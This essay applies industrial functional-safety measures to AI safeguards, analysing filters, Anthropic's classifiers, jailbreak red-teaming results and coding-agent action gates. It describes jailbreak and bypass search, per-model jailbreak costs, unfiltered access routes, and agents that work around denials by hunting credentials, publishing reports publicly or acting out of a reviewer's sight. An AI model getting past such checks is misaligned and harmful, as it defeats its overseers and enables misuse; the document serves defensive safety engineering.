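Marszal is right that both modes call for frequency calculations when nothing can intervene between a fault and the next demand. Where a diagnostic check can stop the process in that gap, merging the modes would leave out the protection that check provides. The length of the gap also matters more than the number of demands in a year. Marszal mentions a batch plant that runs ten batches a day and tests its safety function before each one. Even with a demand every week, which IEC 61508 would class as high-demand, the plant would run about 70 tests between demands, and the product formula would work well.

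### Standing faults and misjudgements

The argument for measuring failures per hour depends entirely on standing faults. These begin at a rate of λ per hour regardless of how many demands arrive, so λ can limit the hazard rate.

Even ordinary hardware doesn't fit this description completely. A note to the definition of PFDavg in IEC 61508 covers failures that demands themselves cause, with a certain probability per demand. For instance, the shock of being opened might work a valve loose. These failures increase in proportion to the number of demands, so a fixed rate per hour can't describe them.

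A working classifier that misjudges a request is even less like a stuck valve. Nothing has broken, and the classifier may judge the next request correctly unless the user has found a bypass that works repeatedly. Suppose a filter misses 1% of hazardous demands, each independently of the others. At ten hazardous demands a day, it lets through an average of one every ten days. At 1,000 a day, it lets through an average of ten a day, and the number keeps growing with traffic because no fault rate limits it.

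## The case that a classifier needs a different measure

Neither PFDavg nor PFH fits easily with a filter that runs all day and passes one harmful request in a hundred. Ordinary software raises the same problem. Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, works through it in detail in the draft book *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* (2017). The main argument is in the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, which compares the standard's two measures with two statistical models of software failure.

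### The Bernoulli and Poisson models

A Bernoulli process is a series of trials that each end in success or failure. Every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and no result affects another. For a filter, each hazardous demand is a trial and p is the miss probability. The chance that the filter blocks n hazardous demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so with p = 0.01 it has about a 37% chance of blocking a hundred in a row. This probability is the same whether the hundred demands arrive within an hour or over ten years, because it depends only on p and the number of demands.

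A Poisson process models failures over time without counting demands. Failures occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). At λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the weak end of SIL 1, a system has about a 92% chance of running for a year without a dangerous failure.

Ladkin finds that λ is exactly PFH, since both give the number of dangerous failures per hour. But p is different from PFDavg, although engineers call both a probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508 defines PFDavg as mean unavailability, and in Ladkin's words, "Lack of performance is not the same thing as unsuccessful performance." Suppose a program restarts between demands, and the demands are far enough apart that it is always ready for the next one. Its PFDavg is zero because it is never unavailable. If it gives a wrong answer to one input in a hundred, p is still 0.01.

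A program that needs a minute to restart after each failure is unavailable some of the time. An engineer can't calculate how much of the time from p alone, because it also depends on when demands arrive.

Another chapter, *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, makes the argument more formally. Wrong answers happen at isolated instants, which take up no time, so only periods out of service contribute to an average over time. Ladkin therefore models software as two Bernoulli processes, one for when it is ready and fails with probability p, and one for when it is out of service and fails with probability 1.

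Ladkin calls PFDavg and the Bernoulli probability "two different concepts without a useful relation". That goes too far for anyone who wants to know how much harm gets through, because an average over demands includes both. If the software is out of service for a fraction U of the time, and demands arrive independently of that, then

share of hazardous demands missed = U + (1 − U)p

The IEC's vocabulary describes an unavailable item as one that is not in a state to perform as required, which might include a filter that is about to misjudge the next request. But engineers usually calculate PFDavg as λτ/2, which contains only a fault rate and a test interval, so the result leaves out wrong judgements whether or not the definition covers them.

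### Whether systematic failures have probabilities

Because IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic, some engineers conclude that statistics cannot apply. In *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on protecting particle accelerators, Carrone (2016) states that probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic faults, so directly measuring a program's failure probability is not feasible. On this view, a filter's miss probability would mean very little.

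Ladkin accepts that a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time. But when inputs arrive by chance, the failures also occur by chance. Ladkin replied "Exactly so" when Peter Bishop described the Bernoulli model as estimating the likelihood of not hitting a defective region of the input space.

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) point out in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* that a deterministic program can also be unpredictable. Their example is a pseudo-random number generator, which always gives the same output for the same starting value but is designed to produce numbers that nobody can predict without running it. They add that real computers don't always produce the same result from the same input. If a program runs across several processors, for instance, some other component may affect the result.

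Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, make a more specific objection. They accept that each run of a program ends in success or failure, but deny that the probability of failure is usually the same for every run. One of their examples is a program with a counter that wraps round to zero after 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and then fails. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. They also note that defects cluster. In a program with ten components and ten defects, the most likely arrangement is that two components contain all ten.

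Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini replied in the same journal with *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022). They call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because anyone assessing such a program should sample all the dates on which it will run. Ladkin likewise argues in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that the examples break the conditions for using the model.

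Littlewood and Strigini also describe a case in which the conditions seem plausible. A nuclear reactor's protection system may face one demand a year, so the result of one demand is unlikely to affect the next. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the target for the main protection system's software was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this target. The target was modest because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup.

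Sizewell B is good evidence that software can have a meaningful failure probability per demand, but its conditions are very different from those of an AI filter. People rephrase blocked requests, and if one version gets through, a similar one probably will too. As an extreme case, suppose a filter always misses one phrasing, which 1% of hazardous demands use, and blocks everything else. Its miss probability is 1%, the same as that of a filter that misses 1% of hazardous demands at random. But a user who discovers the phrasing can use it to get every later request through.

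The 1% figure still gives the correct average number of misses for that mix of requests, because averages add up even when events are not independent. But it doesn't measure how long a run of misses might be, and any confidence bound that assumes independent trials will be too tight when misses come in runs.

### A reply from inside the standard

A defender of PFDavg can point to the note about failures that demands themselves cause, which counts them towards PFDavg alongside hidden faults. A further note warns that tests can't detect such failures, so engineers must identify them and include them in the calculation. With γ for their probability per demand, and as long as both contributions are small,

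PFDavg ≈ λτ/2 + γ

If γ may include wrong judgements, this is nearly the same as the sum above, and a classifier doesn't need a new measure.

The choice of reading can change the SIL. As an invented example, suppose a classifier faces a hazardous demand once every few years, so the low-demand table applies. It is out of service 0.2% of the time and misjudges 1% of hazardous demands. On Ladkin's reading, its PFDavg is 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. With the misjudgements included, it is about 0.012, which is only SIL 1.

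The note was clearly written with equipment in mind, such as the valve that works loose under the shock of opening. Its warning about tests doesn't apply well to a classifier. No test can find the valve's damage in advance because the damage doesn't exist yet, but developers can estimate a classifier's miss probability by running it on examples whose correct answers they know.

Still, the notes make it hard to defend a PFDavg that leaves out a known chance of failing at each demand. Anyone who quotes the combined figure should also give its two parts, since an operator has to reduce each in a different way.

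### Out of service or wrong

All three AI safeguards can fail in both ways. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Safeguard | Out of service | Wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The filter crashes, and the system sends requests straight to the model | The filter passes a request for weapon instructions disguised as fiction |
| Action gate | A developer adds a tool whose actions skip the gate | The gate allows a command that deletes customer records because it resembles routine cleaning |
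| Escalation review | A wrong setting sends alerts to an inbox that nobody reads | Reviewers examine a dangerous account and close the case |

An outage is a standing fault with a beginning and an end, so the fraction of time out of service, U, is a PFDavg as the standard defines it. The number of outages per hour is a PFH, and multiplying it by their average length in hours gives U. U may be all an operator needs when hazardous demands are rare, but when they are frequent, the operator also needs to know how often outages begin and how long they last, because a single long outage can let many hazardous demands through.

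A wrong judgement has no duration, so the suitable measure is the probability of a miss per hazardous demand. Multiplying it by the number of hazardous demands per hour gives misses per hour. If demands arrive as a Poisson process and misses are independent, the misses also form a Poisson process, and its rate matches PFH as Ladkin describes. But that rate rises with traffic, so on its own it is a weak measure of how good the classifier is.

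A hypothetical classifier faces 1,000 hazardous demands a day and wrongly passes 1% of them, or ten a day. Once every 1,000 hours it also goes down for an hour, and all traffic passes unchecked. Each outage lets through about 42 hazardous demands, which averages about one a day. Finding and fixing outages in half the time would reduce the total only from about 11 a day to about 10.5. Lowering the miss probability would help far more, but proof testing can't do that. The developers would have to retrain the classifier, which makes it a new item that needs new evidence, or make it stricter, which would block more harmless requests.

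Some failures fall between the two kinds. Ladkin observes that even in ordinary software the boundary depends on the design. An engineer might count an endless loop as a period out of service or as a single failed trial. Or suppose an update accidentally loosens a filter's threshold, and for a week it misses 30% of hazardous demands instead of 1%. The mistake has a start and an end, like an outage, but the filter still catches most hazardous demands. A phrasing that always gets past the filter also causes a failure with a start and an end if the developers eventually close the gap, but the failure affects only requests that use that phrasing. In such cases the operator needs the failure's start and end dates and the miss probability between them. A yearly average would hide the bad week, which raises it by only about half a percentage point.

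### Whether a learned component can have a SIL

Analysts can set a SIL for a function without knowing what technology will carry it out. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) makes this point about control systems in general. The risk analysis treats the system as a black box, so an AI system can need a SIL like any other system, although showing that it has reached that SIL is harder than setting it.

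The two engineers, from Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, begin by observing that machine learning is a form of statistics. A classifier finds a boundary between two groups of examples, and some cases will fall on the wrong side. Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing a single measurement with a cut-off. If the developers know how the measurement varies within each group, they can calculate the probability of each kind of error exactly. Normally they have to estimate that variation from a sample, so the error probabilities are uncertain too.

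Braband and Schäbe propose that the classifier's errors should count towards the allowance for random dangerous failures. For example, if a function may fail on 5% of demands and equipment faults account for 1%, the classifier may misjudge about 4%. This treats wrong judgements as random failures, which IEC 61508 doesn't do for software. Part 3 of the standard also marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe think this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system, so it doesn't rule out AI that performs the function itself.

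ISO and IEC have since addressed the question directly in TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. India adopted the text unchanged as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards don't cover the use of AI, and some explicitly forbid it. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

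- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can find additional methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- **Class III:** no known methods achieve a sufficient reduction in risk.

Parts of a single component can belong to different classes. The ordinary code libraries under a neural network may be Class I, but according to the report, the deep learning model itself is likely to be Class II or III. Most AI filters are deep learning models. A filter that blocks requests without human approval would also seem to belong in the report's usage level A1, which covers AI that can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. A Class II model at that level must meet extra requirements, and the report offers no accepted route for a Class III model.

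The successor to TR 5469 is a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, which will set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, from Germany's standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025. Developers are to use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

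Some doubts about SILs are older than machine learning. The aviation software standard DO-178C, which Daniels and Tudor quote, warns that developing software to a given level doesn't imply a failure rate for it. Carrone raises the related difficulty that a developer may be unable to prove that software has achieved its SIL if nobody can derive its failure rate with confidence. Developers of a learned classifier have an advantage here because they can measure its errors on test cases. But the results may be discouraging, and the choice between the low-demand and high-demand columns of the SIL table still matters.

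Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared the leading image classifiers of the time with the SIL tables. The classifiers made more than one error in 100 images, which put them at best in the lowest band for failures per use and in no band for failures per hour. At ten images a second, even the most lenient aviation target for which Lohn gives a number, one failure in 1,000 hours, would allow only one error in 36 million images. Classifiers have improved a great deal since, but the comparison also fits safeguards poorly because it treats every image as a demand, whereas a filter's miss probability is measured only on hazardous ones.

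Despite "long-standing reservations about SILs", Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that equivalent standards for the most advanced AI models could be an impactful direction for research. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use. They see a possible parallel to SILs in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, but they expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for systems this uncertain.

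The AI companies' levels are only loosely parallel to SILs. They mainly concern how dangerous a model's capabilities are and what protection those capabilities call for, while a SIL specifies how reliable the protection must be. A developer could decide that a model needs a strong filter without stating what share of hazardous demands the filter may miss. A SIL equivalent for filters would have to set that limit, define the mix of requests it applies to, and separately limit how long the filter may be out of service.

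## Filters that screen every request

A company that runs a popular AI model may put millions of requests a day through its filter. If every request is a demand, the filter exceeds the low-demand limit of one demand a year within a second, so it belongs in high-demand mode, or in continuous mode if screening counts as part of the service's normal operation. If only hazardous requests are demands, the mode depends on how often people make the kind of request the filter is meant to stop. If they very rarely do, the filter is in low-demand mode.

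Process engineers have the same problem with equipment that does both routine and emergency work. Jin and colleagues calculate the total demand rate by adding the rate of critical demands, on which safety depends, to the rate of non-critical demands. A blowout preventer's pipe ram is used routinely, so its total rate puts it in high-demand mode, but its critical rate alone may be low-demand. They use PFD for such equipment because it is the critical demands that matter for safety.

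The case for counting only hazardous demands is even stronger for a filter. A non-critical demand at least makes the pipe ram close, but a harmless request doesn't require the filter to block anything, so a filter that has crashed and lets everything through still handles harmless requests correctly.

Counting every request can also make a useless filter look excellent. Suppose a model gets a million requests a day, ten of them hazardous. With the filter switched off, ten harmful answers get through, or one failure per 100,000 requests. If each request counts as a demand, that rate of 10⁻⁵ is within the SIL 4 band for low-demand mode. Failures per request are a sensible measure only for false alarms, since any harmless request could trigger one.

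Continuous mode is also hard to justify for a filter. A burner control can create a hazard just by failing, but a failed filter does no harm until someone sends a hazardous request. This difference matters less when people request the same kind of harm every few seconds, because there is hardly any time to repair the filter before the next request.

The drawback of counting only hazardous demands is that someone has to estimate how many there are. Jin and colleagues note that IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 point to the need to monitor critical demands, but in 2011 they had seen little evidence that companies did so.

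### One filter and two hazards

Suppose a filter has a 1% chance of missing each hazardous request, whatever its kind. It guards against a common harm, such as help writing scam messages, and a catastrophic one, such as help making a biological weapon.

| | Common harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous demands | 10 a day | 1 every two years |
| Mode | High-demand | Low-demand |
| Harmful events per hour | 4 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
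| Average time between harmful events | 10 days | 200 years |

IEC 61508 assigns modes to safety functions, and this filter carries out two such functions. A company therefore can't describe the whole filter as high-demand or low-demand, or give it a single hazard rate. The rate for the common harm, one more scam message every ten days, is about 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1 in the PFH column. The company might still tolerate that rate, yet find one catastrophe in 200 years far too many.

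The 200-year figure depends on what counts as one demand. It holds only if the person who appears every two years sends one request and gives up. If that person rewords the request 100 times, and each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a single answer can cause the harm, the average time between harmful events falls from 200 years to about three. An operator has to decide whether to count requests or people, and use the same unit for the demand rate and the miss probability.

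A project as difficult as making a weapon probably needs many answers. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, and the misses are independent, someone who asks eight questions once each has about a 3 in 100 billion chance of getting at least six through. With unlimited retries, getting six answers would take about 600 requests on average. Almost all of those would be blocked, which would give the company nearly 600 chances to notice the user.

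For harms that need a lot of help from a model, a filter's independent misses matter much less than a method that gets past it repeatedly. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should stop. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak nonuniversal if it works for only one or a few prompts. A universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of questions in some field. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an earlier Anthropic filter, it effectively turns the model into one without safeguards.

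Most people who send a harmful request don't have such a method. For them, the probability of missing a hazardous demand is the right measure in any mode, as long as the operator measures it separately for each hazard.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer filter from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it works in two stages:

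1. A probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. The probe is a small calculation that reuses the model's own internal activity, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and this classifier 45%, and the system refuses the request if the result is too high.

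The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe only passes exchanges on for a closer look. Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, which runs a system on real traffic alongside the existing service, typically without letting its decisions affect users. Over the month to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000.

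Both stages have to catch a hazardous exchange, because one that the probe fails to escalate never reaches the classifier. Their failure probabilities therefore roughly add, instead of multiplying as they would for independent layers of protection. To take invented figures, if the probe missed 0.5% of hazardous demands and the classifier wrongly cleared 0.5% of the rest, the system would miss about 1%. This is why the designers need the probe to escalate readily.

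Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% flag rate as the share of queries refused, while Anthropic's summary describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all flags are false alarms. The flag rate is not a miss probability, because it doesn't count the hazardous requests that got through, and it isn't the rate of hazardous demands either. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier for another model, Claude Fable 5, and expected it to trigger on many fewer harmless requests. A change like that lowers the flag rate even if just as many people ask for help with weapons.

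Two other results are closer to a miss probability. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about one in twenty of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe on its own against about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Both figures come from deliberate attacks, so they may not apply to the mix of harmful requests that ordinary users send.

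### Vulnerabilities per query and per hour

Anthropic also paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, to attack four versions of the filter. The testers had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as complete as one from a model without safeguards. They call the method universal if it gets such answers to all eight.

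The last-generation system checks requests and answers separately. The exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request. The two-stage cascade screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute before using a better one. The production system replaces that first classifier with the probe.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Hours to discovery |
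|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 (average of the four universal ones) |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 (the one universal one) |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 (average of all five) |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 (the only one) |

The improvement is less certain than it appears from the rates, because the counts are so small. If the production system had been no better than the last generation, testers would have been expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with marking guides, and paying more for universal methods. Those changes may have made each query more likely to find a vulnerability,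 in which case the table understates the improvement.

The hours are harder to compare because they don't all cover the same kind of vulnerability, and they count only the time of people who succeeded. The one successful tester of the production system reported spending 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours, according to an estimate from usage logs. Someone planning an attack can't know in advance whether they will be the one who succeeds, so one discovery per 1,736 hours is the better estimate of the effort required, though it is very rough because it is based on a single discovery.

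Neither unit gives the share of hazardous demands that the filter misses. Each vulnerability is a method that could get many requests past the filter, so the figures are more like the fault rate λ of a valve, except that they are based on attackers' effort instead of calendar time. To convert them to calendar time, an operator has to estimate how much effort attackers are putting in. At one discovery per 1,736 hours, attackers who together spend about 29 hours a day on similar work would find a new method every 60 days.

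The attackers' skill also matters. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Security Leaderboard* how much skill can change the result. In July 2026 their organisation, FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of several leading models, including filters. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as biology or cyberattacks.

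| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

With the same safeguards in place, the success rate per combination for Grok 4.5 was 6% for random search and 77% for the expert. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The tests also left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, so the two zeros don't show how long a persistent attacker would need.

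### A reusable bypass as a standing fault

Once someone has found a bypass that works repeatedly, anyone can use it until the developers fix it. It is therefore a standing fault, but only for the requests that use it. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unblock only minor bad behaviour while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs. A bypass for cyberattacks may leave the protection against biological weapons intact, so that only one of the filter's safety functions has failed. On Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks in four of their five fields but none in biology.

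A valve works until it sticks, but the weakness that a bypass exploits may have been in the classifier since it was trained. The weakness does no harm until someone finds it, so the relevant period runs from discovery to repair. Unlike the rate at which valves stick, the rate of discovery depends on how many people are searching.

If a bypass appears every 60 days and stays open for three days, the filter's average unavailability is 3/60, or 5%. Someone who tries the bypass currently circulating, at a time unrelated to its discovery, has a 5% chance of success. A user who types a harmful request without the bypass still has a 1% chance.

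If 10% of hazardous demands come from people who would use a circulating bypass, the filter misses about 1.5% overall:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.015

The methods of low-demand mode work well for these users. The developers can lower the 5% by finding bypasses sooner and fixing them faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the classifiers as a protection, along with the company's search for widely available universal jailbreaks and its fixes for those it finds. In the terms of IEC 61508, the search is a proof test and the fix is a repair, like those a plant carries out on a valve.

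### Attackers who find a bypass first

If someone searches for a bypass in private and sends the dangerous request only after finding one, their chance of getting through is close to 100%, rather than the 5% average.

Suppose one such attacker appears every two years. The product formula gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 harmful events a year, or one in 40 years. But if each attacker keeps searching until they find a bypass, there is a harmful event every two years. The formula underestimates the rate by a factor of 20 because it holds only when demands arrive independently of faults, and these attackers time their demands to coincide with a fault.

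If there are many attackers, almost every discovery leads to harm. The hazard rate is then at least the frequency of discovery, which is about six a year in this example, or 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The joining formula reaches the same limit for a valve when a demand nearly always arrives before a repair. The hazard rate could be much higher if the person who finds the bypass shares it. Closing each bypass in one day instead of three would reduce later use but wouldn't stop the person who found it from using it at once.

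When attackers are searching for bypasses, the frequency of discovery is a better measure than the filter's average unavailability. A monthly figure goes out of date as more people search, so developers should also report discoveries per hour of skilled effort, or the cost of each discovery. They can lower the frequency by making bypasses harder to find, or by banning accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, which slows the search.

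### Harms that take weeks of help

Repair time matters again if the attacker needs help over a long period. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) focus on this kind of harm in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They consider beginners with less than $30,000 who need more than two weeks to have any chance of causing a large-scale disaster, and they measure a safeguard by how much time it adds.

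Let Q be the number of hazardous requests such a person would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) the total time spent getting around the safeguards for r requests. With safeguards, the person needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the point that would otherwise take r/Q days. In symbols,

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

where p is the probability of success after that much time. For instance, 40 requests at two a day would take 20 days. If getting around the filter takes another 30, the person reaches the same chance of success only after 50 days, and anyone who would give up before then never reaches it. The developers estimate E(r) from red-teaming and combine it with expert estimates of how long people would persist.

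A universal jailbreak reduces E(r) to almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by letting the safeguards suddenly fail after many months of use. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because anyone who starts after the failure still has weeks of work ahead. A developer who responds within one month would act before the risk passes that limit. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that need only a few requests or a few days as an open problem.

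The bypass that opens for three days in every 60 would be of limited use to an attacker who needs 14 days of help. Starting when a bypass appears, the attacker would need five openings, which would take about eight months. This assumes, as Clymer and colleagues do, that asking more questions per day doesn't speed up the work. An attacker who could collect all the answers in one afternoon would need only one opening.

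The simulation also assumes that the release of a jailbreak doesn't change the frequency or spacing of people's attempts. Clymer and colleagues accept that people may share jailbreaks publicly, and some people would probably make attempts because they had heard of a jailbreak. These attempts would all begin soon after the release, so the risk could pass the limit sooner than in the simulation. The company would then need to respond faster, and it should test its response time against a surge of attempts as well as a steady rate.

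### When the filter is off

During a filter outage, requests get through without any bypass, so the outage affects ordinary users as well as attackers. Some systems are designed to allow this. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the content filter on its Azure AI service is down or can't finish in time, the request still goes through unfiltered. The response then contains an error message, which allows the customer's software to withhold the answer. The alternative is to block every request during an outage, which is safer but stops the service for everyone, just as a spurious trip shuts down a plant.

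Operators notice some outages quickly. *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, records that detection of unsafe topics failed intermittently on 27 October 2026. Cloudflare announced at 16:31 UTC that it was investigating, and three minutes later that it had identified the issue.

Flags on ordinary traffic can help reveal an outage, though not a bypass. A false alarm on a harmless request shows that the filter can still act, much as routine closing tests the pipe ram. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would average about 21 flags an hour. If traffic is steady, the chance of an hour with none is less than one in a billion, so an hour without flags almost certainly means that something has broken.

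This check works only if the operator counts flags separately for each route to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an outage from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had stopped the filter from blocking biological weapons requests and from logging flags on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. At the later flag rate of 0.05%, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags, although contractors' requests may differ from customers'. The filter kept working on other routes, so the company-wide count would not have dropped to zero.

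Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages, and the model marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The long outage seems to have done no harm because there was no serious demand on the filters during that time.

That result is weak evidence of how dangerous a similar outage would be elsewhere. If the hypothetical filter with two hazards were off for all users for 11 months, about 3,300 requests for the common harm would get through instead of 33. For the catastrophic harm, the chance of at least one harmful event would be 37% instead of about 0.5%.

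Testing the classifier on its own doesn't reveal failures of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in tests of the earlier filter, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to result from a flaw in how Anthropic had deployed the system.

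An attacker might also look for a route that has no filter, rather than try to bypass one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors before April 2026. The public filter's average reliability would not have mattered for someone who took that route.

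## Gates that check an agent's actions

An agent reacts when an action gate blocks its command, as attackers react when a filter refuses them, but the agent does so even when nobody is attacking. It still has a task to finish, so it may try again or look for another route to the same result. One denial can therefore cause the next demand, which violates the product formula's assumption that demands arrive independently of the safeguard.

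Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for gates on their coding agents, which are programs that use an AI model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's gate for Claude Code is called auto mode, and OpenAI's gate for Codex is called Auto-review. Each gate replaces a person who would otherwise approve actions one at a time.

### How auto mode routes actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three routes:

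1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that match a rule the user has set, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests.

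The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together 0.4%. Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so a harmful action gets through if either stage misses it, as in Anthropic's two-stage filter.

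The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Because the classifier doesn't read the explanations, the agent can't use them to sway its decision. Tool output may contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file or web page to take control of the agent. A separate probe scans for prompt injections.

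After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person takes over the approvals. In March, unattended runs ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working in an unattended run, but the blocked action still doesn't go ahead.

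### Review at the sandbox boundary

Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default lets it change files only in certain folders and gives it no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent reviews an action only when Codex asks to go beyond those limits. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

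OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that a denied agent must not pursue the same outcome by a workaround and must either find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. Because the second count covers only recent reviews, occasional false alarms in a long run don't add up to an interruption. Auto mode counts denials over the whole session. With a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless actions, a session would reach twenty denials after about 5,000 checked actions even if none were dangerous.

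The sandbox limits harm without any judgment of intentions, but it also determines which actions Auto-review checks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

### Demands that follow a denial

Some dangerous actions begin with an ordinary failure. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent hit a login error and started searching for other credentials. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A denial by the gate is a similar obstacle, so even a false alarm can lead to a hazardous demand if the agent replaces a harmless action with a risky one.

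Experiments with fixed operating-system limits suggest that denials cluster strongly. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 89 tasks to twelve coding agents. Under the strictest limits, only a third of the 2,051 trials with complete records hit a limit. But trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denials each, compared with 1.4 for trials that hit limits on administrator privileges. Five tasks accounted for half of all denials. Most of the blocked actions were probably harmless, and the agents received an error message with no explanation.

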